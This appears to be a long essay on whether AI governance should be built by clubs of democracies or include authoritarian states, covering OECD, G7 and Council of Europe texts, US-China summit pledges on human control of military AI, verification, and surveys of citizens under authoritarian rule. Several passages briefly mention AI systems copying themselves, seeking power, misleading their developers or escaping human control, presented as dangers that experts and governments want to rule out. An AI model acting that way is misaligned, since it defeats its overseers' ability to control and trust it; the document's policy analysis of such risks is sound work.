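Charles Kupchan argued against a league of democracies in *Minor League, Major Problems* (2008). He expected it to create a new divide between democracies and other states and to make cooperation with China and Russia harder. He also doubted that democracies agreed with each other enough to make up for these harms. Stephen Stedman, who had directed research for a UN panel on security threats, also worried that blocs would harden, and he stressed that democracies cannot solve many problems without other states.

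The closest thing to a test came in December 2021, when the United States invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy. Shortly before it, the Chinese and Russian ambassadors in Washington published a joint article accusing the United States of a Cold War mentality. This fits Kupchan's prediction, but the two governments had been growing closer for years and might have become partners without the summit.

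### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the original supporters as the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina. An expert group of more than fifty people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups helped prepare the text. The supporters were not all democracies, because Türkiye was an OECD member and Freedom House had rated it Not Free the year before.

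Eighteen days later, the G20 (2019), which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, reused most of the text. It supported the OECD's five principles, which concern values, but only took note of the accompanying recommendations on national policy, such as research funding and worker training. Under one of these principles, "AI actors", meaning those who develop, deploy or operate AI, should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

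Three authoritarian governments therefore accepted a text, written largely by democracies, that refers to democracy more clearly than most later summit texts do. A norm's democratic origin evidently need not stop authoritarian governments from accepting it. But the principles were not binding, and a government could read "AI actors" as referring mainly to companies. The G20 also adopted them before the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, when agreement was probably easier.

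The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. According to Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, the process began as a Japanese project, then converged with talks between the United States and the EU and with promises that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies. By May 2024 a "Friends Group" of 53 countries, including Brunei and Laos, had endorsed the results. Brunei and Laos are authoritarian, and both later joined China's WAICO.

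Groups on AI have so far overlapped more than Kupchan's argument would suggest. Chinese institutions do complain of division, but not mainly about norms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a framework centred on the UN and blames export controls and "technological blockades" for shrinking the room for cooperation. If that is a fair guide to Chinese opinion, chip restrictions have deepened the division between blocs more than texts on values have.

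### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the most demanding text of this kind. Its preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), calls for a "globally applicable legal framework" but also refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values". These aims conflict if some states do not share those values.

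The Council's member states, including Azerbaijan and Türkiye, took part in the drafting by right. The Council also admitted the EU and eleven interested non-member states that it considered to share its values and aims (Council of Europe, 2024). One of the eleven was the Holy See, an absolute monarchy. None of the eleven was African, and Japan was the only one from East or South Asia.

The convention has clauses that few authoritarian governments could honestly accept. Each party must try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine the separation of powers or the independence of judges. It must also protect people's access to public debate and, when an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, give that person enough information to contest its decisions.

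But the democracies that drafted the convention also weakened it by leaving gaps that suited their own governments. National defence falls outside the convention, and no party has to apply it to work that protects national security, although such work must still respect international law. A party may apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures.

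The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed only one ratification in October 2026, from the EU, which is not a member state. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped draft the convention, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed it. Because of a waiting period of at least three months, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

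The Council of Europe can invite countries that did not help draft the convention only once it is in force, and only if every party agrees (Council of Europe, 2025). Ghana, a democracy, therefore cannot join yet, while Azerbaijan can already sign.

### Democracies outside the clubs

Ghana's position is common. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted the countries that had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a G7 statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries had taken part in none.

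| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Wealth and region seem to explain these figures better than regime type does. The figures do not measure the exclusion of autocracies, since China took part in two of the initiatives and Saudi Arabia in at least three. Ghana, Botswana and Jamaica, all democracies, took part in none. Only 75 countries took part in any, and V-Dem counts 87 democracies, so at least 12 democracies would have been outside even if every participant had been a democracy.

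The absences affected what governments discussed. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, received relatively little attention in the major initiatives. This is the neglect of outsiders that Sen associates with closed impartiality. Most of this neglect would remain even if the initiatives expelled every autocracy.

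Kerry, writing about a leaked draft, thinks the count overstates the importance of formal membership. He argues that it makes sense for G7 countries to go first because they have the most advanced AI industries, and that small groups of like-minded countries can act faster than 193 governments with very different interests. He adds that African leaders attend G7 summits as guests and that every UNESCO member took part in adopting its recommendation on AI. His point about speed is fair, at least for the Hiroshima process, but summit guests have much less influence on a text than its drafters.

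Chesterman (2026), the principal researcher for the UN body, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the most important AI documents have "hardly been 'global'". He also observes that human rights norms developed partly because governments deliberately sought wide participation before deep obligations. A club of democracies that starts with demanding rules reverses that order. The OECD principles required little and spread within weeks, while the Council of Europe convention requires much more and has hardly spread. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that a club will find it hard to set strict rules and have them adopted globally in a short time.

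### Admission by conduct

As a compromise, democracies could write the rules and then admit any state that follows them, however its government came to power. A state that stopped following the rules would lose its place. This differs from testing governments before they may negotiate, because the democracies would already have settled the text, and a repressive government could not weaken it in exchange for signing.

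The Global Partnership on AI grew out of the G7 and now works with the OECD. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the OECD recommendation and show that it plays a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". It must continue to meet these conditions after joining. The OECD reports that Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Either the members judged its AI policy separately from its treatment of dissidents, or they did not apply the human rights condition strictly.

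The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a stricter example from outside AI, asks governments to publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining, and to let independent groups help check the figures. Azerbaijan was the first country to meet its standard, in 2009. Its government later made it very difficult for such groups to work. The initiative suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, and Azerbaijan left immediately. Enforcing the rule on independent groups preserved the standard's credibility, but campaigners in Azerbaijan lost whatever protection membership had given them.

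Admitting countries based on their conduct also leaves Habermas's objection largely unanswered, because countries that join late accept rules they had no chance to contest. The Council of Europe convention, for example, allows only federal states to make reservations. Its amendments take effect only if every party accepts them, so a new member could block a change but would need every other party's consent to make one.

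The founders could instead promise to reopen the text after five years, with all members taking part on equal terms. Malawi could then ask for an exception to the rule about doctors. A repressive member could also ask for an exception for state security, but it would have to persuade governments that had already followed the stricter rule. The founders could also let a state propose changes only after it has followed the rules for some years. The UN advisory body doubts that opening existing clubs to new supporters will bring in enough countries to keep pace with the spread of AI, and a waiting period would slow recruitment further.

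## Safety bargains and shared values

Democracies can agree on rules for courts and elections without China. But they need the Chinese government's cooperation, whether or not it represents the Chinese people, to prevent a Chinese missile system from firing by mistake or a Chinese AI model from escaping its developers' control. They could make two kinds of agreement, each with different members. Whether that would work depends on why governments keep their agreements.

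### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose two rival nuclear states agree that no AI system may launch a missile unless a human gives the order.

If each government keeps the rule only because it fears the other's machines, the agreement is a modus vivendi, a bargain that lasts as long as it suits both sides. The fear is reasonable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Each government wants someone like Petrov checking warnings on the other side, and accepts the same on its own side in exchange. If either government believed that a faster, automated launch would win a war, it would have no reason to keep the rule.

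In an overlapping consensus, both sides think the rule is right, though for different moral reasons, so each would keep it even if its rival collapsed. One people might believe that only someone who will answer to God may order so many deaths, and the other that a court must be able to try whoever gave the order.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another possibility in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often settle a particular question without agreeing on the theory behind it, or even discussing it. The two delegations could agree that a human must give the order without discussing why. One general may worry about accidents and a lawyer about responsibility, while the minister may have no settled view. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with deep differences live together, because the losing side loses only one decision and can keep its wider beliefs. His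 term describes how much the parties leave unexplained, whatever their motives, so a modus vivendi can also be incompletely theorised.

People can also agree on an abstract phrase but disagree about what it requires. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define "strategic stability" differently. The rule about launch orders is more useful than such a phrase because both sides know roughly what it forbids.

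### How long a modus vivendi can last

Rawls explains the idea of a modus vivendi in *Political Liberalism* with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. They choose terms that neither would gain by breaking, but each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. He thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was like this. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. Parties to an overlapping consensus, by contrast, have a reason to keep their agreement even as their power grows.

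The history of arms control partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was much weaker. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to join a new one, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. But the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is still in force, although the Soviet Union, one of its main parties, no longer exists. A bargain can outlast the balance of power that produced it if neither side would gain much by breaking it.

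The English philosopher John Gray offers a more ambitious defence in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argues that people can flourish in many ways of life, that the goods people pursue in them often conflict, and that reason cannot rank them all. On this view, states that waited for shared values before agreeing to live in peace would wait forever, so Gray does not consider a modus vivendi second best. He still thinks a legitimate regime must meet some minimum standards.

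Other defenders question whether Rawls's distinction sharply divides real agreements. The political theorist John Horton points out that people can have moral as well as selfish reasons for a compromise, and Fabian Wendt argues that the value of peace can give someone a moral reason to keep an arrangement they consider unjust. A president who keeps the launch rule because she does not want millions to die is acting on a moral reason, even if she distrusts her rival. Rawls himself thought that a modus vivendi could turn into a deeper agreement as people got used to its benefits.

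### Separate agreements for safety and values

The argument for making two kinds of agreement goes like this.

1. A safety agreement works only if whoever controls the dangerous systems keeps it.
2. Some of those systems are under the control of governments that are not entitled to speak for their people.
3. So safety agreements should include those governments.
4. A values agreement says what peoples value, and only someone entitled to speak for a people can say this for them.
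5. So values agreements should include only parties with that standing.

The case for including a government in a safety agreement resembles Taft's test of effective control. If the military council had nuclear missiles, other governments would want its promise about them, because nobody else could keep that promise. They would not have to respect the council, since a bargain requires only that each side expects the other to keep it. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* stresses that toleration in Rawls's sense means more than refraining from force, because it expresses respect for another people's institutions.

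The number of governments that could join a values agreement depends on the test for admitting them. Under Rawls's test, a few unelected governments might qualify, but China at present would not. The proposal therefore calls for worldwide agreement on the dangers of AI but not on values.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at several summits since 2024, and each has published its own account of the results.

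| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | An official summary made the same point |
| Xi's visit to the United States, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and a human involved in any major military action | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

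The Lima statement resembles the example of the two rival states. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement. The American text gives no reason for the principle, so it looks like an incompletely theorised agreement. It also has no procedure for checking compliance.

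Thirteen months after the Lima bargain, under a new president who opposed UN rules on AI in general, the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. The vote suggests that a government may accept a limit in a bargain with a rival but reject a similar one as a global norm. It does not prove that the new president's government wanted machines to launch missiles.

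The September 2026 texts match more closely. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the wording is almost the same except that the American text replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "SI", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference hardly matters as long as officials know which calls on the channel to answer. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

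An incident channel is one bargain that needs no shared values. If AI agents running on American servers began to attack a Chinese power grid, both governments would want to establish quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But the channel would help only if both governments were willing to use it, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China also chose not to continue talks on nuclear arms control after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. These cases fit Rawls's worry that such bargains are unstable, except that a quarrel was enough to interrupt cooperation without any change in the balance of power.

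The terms the two sides agreed in Shenzhen are the least clear. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different rules, because many military decisions are not major actions.

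The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention a military pledge. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, but the account does not present this as a joint commitment.

Even if Bessent accurately described a private understanding between the leaders, the United States could not easily hold China to it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. If American diplomats complained that a Chinese drone swarm had sunk a patrol boat without human approval, Chinese officials could say that their government had never announced a rule requiring it, or that sinking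 a patrol boat is not a major action.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, which is possible in principle because a modus vivendi is meant for rivals. The record so far supports a modest version of the proposal. The two governments can agree on a single sentence about nuclear weapons or a way to contact each other, but they have not yet published a shared text that limits what either may build.

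### Agreement among scientists

Scientists from both countries have gone into more detail at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. They met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

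The Beijing statement proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. A system also should not mislead its developers about whether it could do these things. In Venice, the participants called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to develop ways of verifying each other's safety claims.

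Agreeing to any of these red lines doesn't require a view about elections or censorship, so the statement shows that experts from rival countries can name specific dangers without first settling their political differences. It is weaker evidence that governments could do the same, because the participants represent only themselves and give up no military advantage by signing. They also already cared about extreme risks from AI, and many of them share a scientific training.

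Chinese policy has since moved in a similar direction. Thorbecke reports that a safety framework published in Beijing in September 2026 explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to test whether one of its models could escape human control. The dialogues may have contributed to this, but so may several years of worrying results from AI systems.

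### Values inside safety terms

The proposal assumes that negotiators can separate safety from values. Critics can reply that defining safety requires deciding whom to protect and which harms count. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A 2024 Chinese technical standard for generative AI uses it for a list of risks that begins with content violating "core socialist values". If the American and Chinese governments agreed to recognise each other's AI safety tests, American officials might end up endorsing a test for political censorship.

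"Human control" has a similar problem, because it matters which humans have control. A police chief would consider an AI system out of control if it refused an order to identify protesters, but the protesters would welcome the refusal. Even the Lima statement is compatible with one ruler alone deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

This objection is much stronger against broad phrases than against narrow ones. A ban on launching nuclear missiles without a human order rests on the value judgment that accidental nuclear war would be terrible, but almost nobody in either country disputes that. A rule requiring developers to report any model that has copied itself to outside servers is nearly as specific. Negotiators can therefore limit the problem by listing events instead of promising "safe AI", though they will have to leave out many harms that people reasonably consider matters of safety.

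### What rulers gain

A bargain can also help a ruler stay in power. Thorbecke sees the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with control as a reason for optimism, because officials will not want autonomous machines that threaten the party's grip. But that obsession is also a reason for concern, because techniques that make an AI system reliably obey its operators would make it obey a secret police force too. Rulers have often depended on people who could refuse. In November 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at the Berlin Wall, opened his gate to a crowd without orders, whereas an obedient AI system might have kept it shut.

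Leaders can also use a meeting about shared dangers to protect themselves. Trump and Xi also held talks with Vladimir Putin on the day they met in Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association reports that the three announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the statement Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but they did not set out any steps. Their joint statement also criticised the International Criminal Court, which has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023. Trump, an elected leader, had said they would discuss protecting their countries' sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the court.

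People who live under these governments may still want the bargain. A nuclear war would kill Russians who oppose Putin as well as those who support him, so rulers and their people largely share an interest in preventing one. Their interests differ on surveillance and policing. A safety agreement is therefore easiest to defend when it covers dangers that threaten both, and doesn't commit anyone to share monitoring tools or stay quiet about abuses. The Helsinki signatories combined a security bargain with promises about human rights, and the two governments could try the same with AI, but each added promise would give the other side another reason to refuse.

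### Checking compliance

Governments that distrust each other want proof that the other side is keeping its word. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) presents the history of the 1963 test ban as a warning for AI. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not expert calculations. The negotiators never agreed, and the final treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection most.

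Daley examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computing. Data centres are large and visible, and special chips could record how much work they had done without revealing the details. A joint office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting what either could build.

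A simple model shows what such a system has to achieve. Let *G* be what a government gains from a secret training run, *L* what it loses if the other side finds out, and *p* the probability of discovery. The government has a selfish reason to cheat whenever

*G* > *p* × *L*.

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, inspectors need more than a one-in-four chance of catching a secret run to deter it. But if the run would produce a lasting lead worth 50, the government would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Daley similarly argues that a country that expects a durable advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring. Rawls's worry about shifts in power also implies that the gain, *G*, could rise or the loss, *L*, could fall.

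Better inspection raises *p*, but the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could use in a war, according to work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Daley draws on. More capable AI makes this risk worse because it could help inspectors infer secrets from records that look harmless.

The rule on nuclear launches is even harder to check. A government would have to show a rival how its launch system works, and none is likely to do that. Wreckage from a drone strike may not show whether a person approved the strike. Such promises have to depend mainly on each government's own reasons for caution. Making the promises public can still help, because a government's own officers can cite them if a minister proposes automating the decision.

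### Human rights as an overlapping consensus

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, was more hopeful about shared values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that developers need fair principles for choosing an AI system's values, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and that they do not need to discover the true morality first. He considered three ways to find such principles: a global overlapping consensus around human rights, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and methods for combining people's views, such as voting.

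The human rights route depends on people accepting the same rights for different reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor's *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999) describes Thai reformers who supported democracy and human rights on the basis of Buddhist ideas about non-violence, without relying on Western ideas about the individual. If enough traditions contain their own reasons to support human rights, an AI system that respected those rights would not impose one culture's values on the others. Such overlap would also weaken the case for leaving the choice of values to a club of democracies.

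One criticism is that human rights leave too much open. They rule out an AI system that helps to torture someone, but they do not settle how a system should answer a teenager who asks whether abortion is wrong. Gabriel's later work moved towards procedures. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process, and that developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

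In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney makes the broader objection that efforts to align AI with a single set of universal values repeat a colonial pattern. He draws on Hindu thought to defend duties that vary with people's circumstances. Gabriel could reply that an overlapping consensus lets each tradition keep its own reasons. This answers only part of the objection, because the traditions would still have to accept the same list of rights.

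In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tried something like Gabriel's idea when it included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the "constitution" it used to train its Claude models. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that neither this method nor crowdsourcing nor training on human ratings gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept an AI system's answers to controversial moral questions. Basing the principles on a famous declaration helps a little, but the company still chose which parts to use and how to interpret them.

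Whether the consensus exists is also uncertain. Nearly every government has endorsed human rights in some text, but an overlapping consensus depends on why people accept a norm, and signatures are not enough to establish that. A Saudi official who accepts a human rights clause in return for access to chips is making a bargain. A Saudi woman who believes, based on the Koran, that nobody may force another person's conscience would belong to the consensus even if her government rejected the clause.

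## Hearing citizens without their governments

The Saudi government's signature does not show how many Saudis share that woman's view of conscience. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. If people under authoritarian rule can say what they want AI to respect, negotiators may not need to rely on what their rulers say they want. But people may not answer a stranger honestly, and even honest answers may not entitle anyone to sign a text in their name.

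### Reaching people in authoritarian states

In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million decisions. The site worked in ten languages, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Visitors from a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. But the visitors were self-selected and many were young, educated men, so the results are a poor guide to the views of other people, such as older Saudi women.

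PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records what 1,500 people thought of their conversations with 21 AI models. These people were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. Someone from Tehran who now lives in Toronto can answer with less fear of the Iranian police, so she may be franker, but she may also be less typical of people still in Iran.

The World Values Survey samples more carefully. Its 2017 to 2022 wave covered China, Russia and Iran. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used the Iranian and Russian answers to test how well AI models match the values of different countries. Saudi Arabia last took part in 2003. Interviewers in the current wave ask whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses the provisional data from April 2026, in which 57 per cent of those who gave a view thought AI was good. The samples include Egypt,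 which is authoritarian, but not China, Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia.

Companies that keep online survey panels can reach people in China more easily. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to survey seven countries about AI policy, with 2,036 respondents in China. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had 205 Chinese respondents, two thirds of them under 35. Online panels miss people without internet access, so pollsters for the UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone. The Open Society Foundations surveyed people in China, Russia and Saudi Arabia on other subjects in 2023, although Russia had banned the organisation in 2015.

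Obstacles other than the government can also keep citizens out of international research. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) covers ten countries but leaves out China because participants there could not have used the AI model. Still, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Carter Center's *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey* reports that data as rigorous and broad as its own are now rare for China.

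### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the most regular international consultation on AI. About 1,000 people join an online conversation every two months, in seven languages (Banks, 2025, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*). They answer open questions and vote on each other's answers, and software ranks the answers by how widely people agree with them. Each world region gets places in proportion to its population. Where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region can take a place, first come, first served, so people in Türkiye and Israel could fill a quota for western Asia even if no Saudi answered.

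The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that people across cultures strongly prefer transparency, explanations and recourse when AI makes decisions. These preferences are close to the right to human review that the military council signed up to. The paper also reports that 58 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. That figure is hard to interpret because some participants may never have had a free election. Partners, including AI companies, can propose questions, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*, so participants have less control over the questions than over their answers.

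The organisation counts more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, count 7,522 in the first seven. They also measure how well each sample matches the world's population. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* its share of the population, the score is

1 − ½ × (the sum of all the gaps between *p* and *q*).

Suppose India and China each have 18 per cent of the world's population, but India has 28 per cent of the sample and China 8 per cent, while every other country's share is right. The gaps add up to 20 percentage points, and subtracting half of that, 0.10, from 1 gives a score of 0.90. The dialogues averaged only 0.60 by country, so about 40 per cent of the places would have to move to other countries for the sample to match the population. Researchers can give extra weight to the answers of a few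 Chinese participants, but weighting cannot make up for having no Iranian participants.

| Project | People | Countries | China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, 2016–2018 | Millions | 233, including territories | At least China, Russia and Saudi Arabia |
| World Values Survey, 2017–2022 | More than 80,000 | About 60 | China, Russia and Iran |
| Open Society Foundations, 2023 | 36,344 | 30 | China, Russia and Saudi Arabia |
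| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 38, by residence | No samples there |
| *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, 2025 | 829 | 4 | China |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | 14,239 | 7 | China |
| World Values Survey, data to April 2026 | 40,960 | 24 | None so far |
| Global Dialogues, first seven | 7,522 | About 55 to 65 each time | No guaranteed places |

Researchers have reached people in all four countries, but none of these projects asked a careful sample of people in all four about AI.

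The UN could do more of this itself. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the UN has held more than 60 similar online dialogues for peacebuilding, including in Yemen, Iraq and Bahrain. The UN relied instead on written submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a campaign to add a citizens' track.

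### Preference falsification and list experiments

People who fear their government may tell a pollster what they think it wants to hear. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people misstate their opinions, in public or in surveys, out of fear or prudence. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the collapse of communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Because people hid their discontent, others who were discontented thought they were alone and hid theirs too. Once a few protested safely, many more joined them, and governments that had looked secure fell within weeks.

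A list experiment can detect some of the views that people hide from pollsters. Suppose 85 per cent of people tell a pollster that the police should use AI to read private messages. Researchers then divide 2,000 other people at random into two equal groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee", and the other sees the same three plus the statement about the police. Each person says how many statements they agree with, but not which. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, the difference is 0.6, so about 60 per cent support the police reading messages. The 25-point gap between the poll and the experiment is a rough estimate of how many people hid their view from the pollster.

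No one can tell what a person thinks of the police unless she agrees with all four statements or none. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people would accept or reject all of them.

### The Russian experiments

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) used this method to measure support for Vladimir Putin, with about 1,600 respondents in each survey. They also used it to measure support for figures whom Russians could safely like or dislike, such as former Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

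| Survey | Person | Support when asked directly | Support by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% or 79% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% or 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| March 2021 | Alexei Navalny, opposition leader | 22% | 23% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% or 55% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% or 23% |

Where the table has two figures, the researchers used different lists. In 2015 the gap for Putin was small enough to be chance. By 2021 it was around 20 points, but the gap for Castro was similar, and few Russians can have been afraid to admit disliking Castro. The gap for Putin is therefore more likely to come from people undercounting when a list gets longer, an error called artificial deflation, than from fear. There was also almost no gap for Navalny, though the authorities had just arrested him and one would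 expect his supporters to hide their views.

Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but do not rule out some falsification. Without the questions about Castro, they could easily have reported that a fifth of Russians were lying.

### The dispute over China

Researchers using the same method in China disagree more widely. In *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang summarise earlier studies and report their own 2018 online survey of 1,602 people. The anthropologist Jason Hickel adds a later study, by Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Support for government in China*.

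| Study | What it measured | Support by list | Gap from direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2016 | Trust in central government | 88% | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu, 2018 | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019 | Confidence in national government | 66% | 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2022 | Trust in central government | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024 | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | More than 20 points |

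Hickel's comparison shows majority support for the government or its leader in every study. Carter, Carter and Schick treat their figures as upper limits because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either. But if Chinese respondents undercount items on long lists, as Russians seem to, real support could be higher than these estimates. Tang's team interviewed a nationally representative sample in person, while the online samples used by Robinson and Tannenberg and by Nicholson and Huang were younger and better educated than the population.

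Other evidence is also mixed. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) finds that in many authoritarian states people skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which casts doubt on the idea that most respondents there are pretending. But people skip more of these questions in states with no competitive election for the top office, such as China. People also have motives other than fear for misstating their views. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adapt their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than people who do not.

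The gap varied widely by subject, which may be the study's most useful result for AI. It was about 5 points for trust in local government, 14 for trust in the central government, and 23 for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had just allowed Xi to stay in power indefinitely. Chinese respondents can probably say frankly whether a hospital should explain an AI diagnosis, but they have more reason to be careful about cameras that track protesters, where their government's view is also least likely to match their own.

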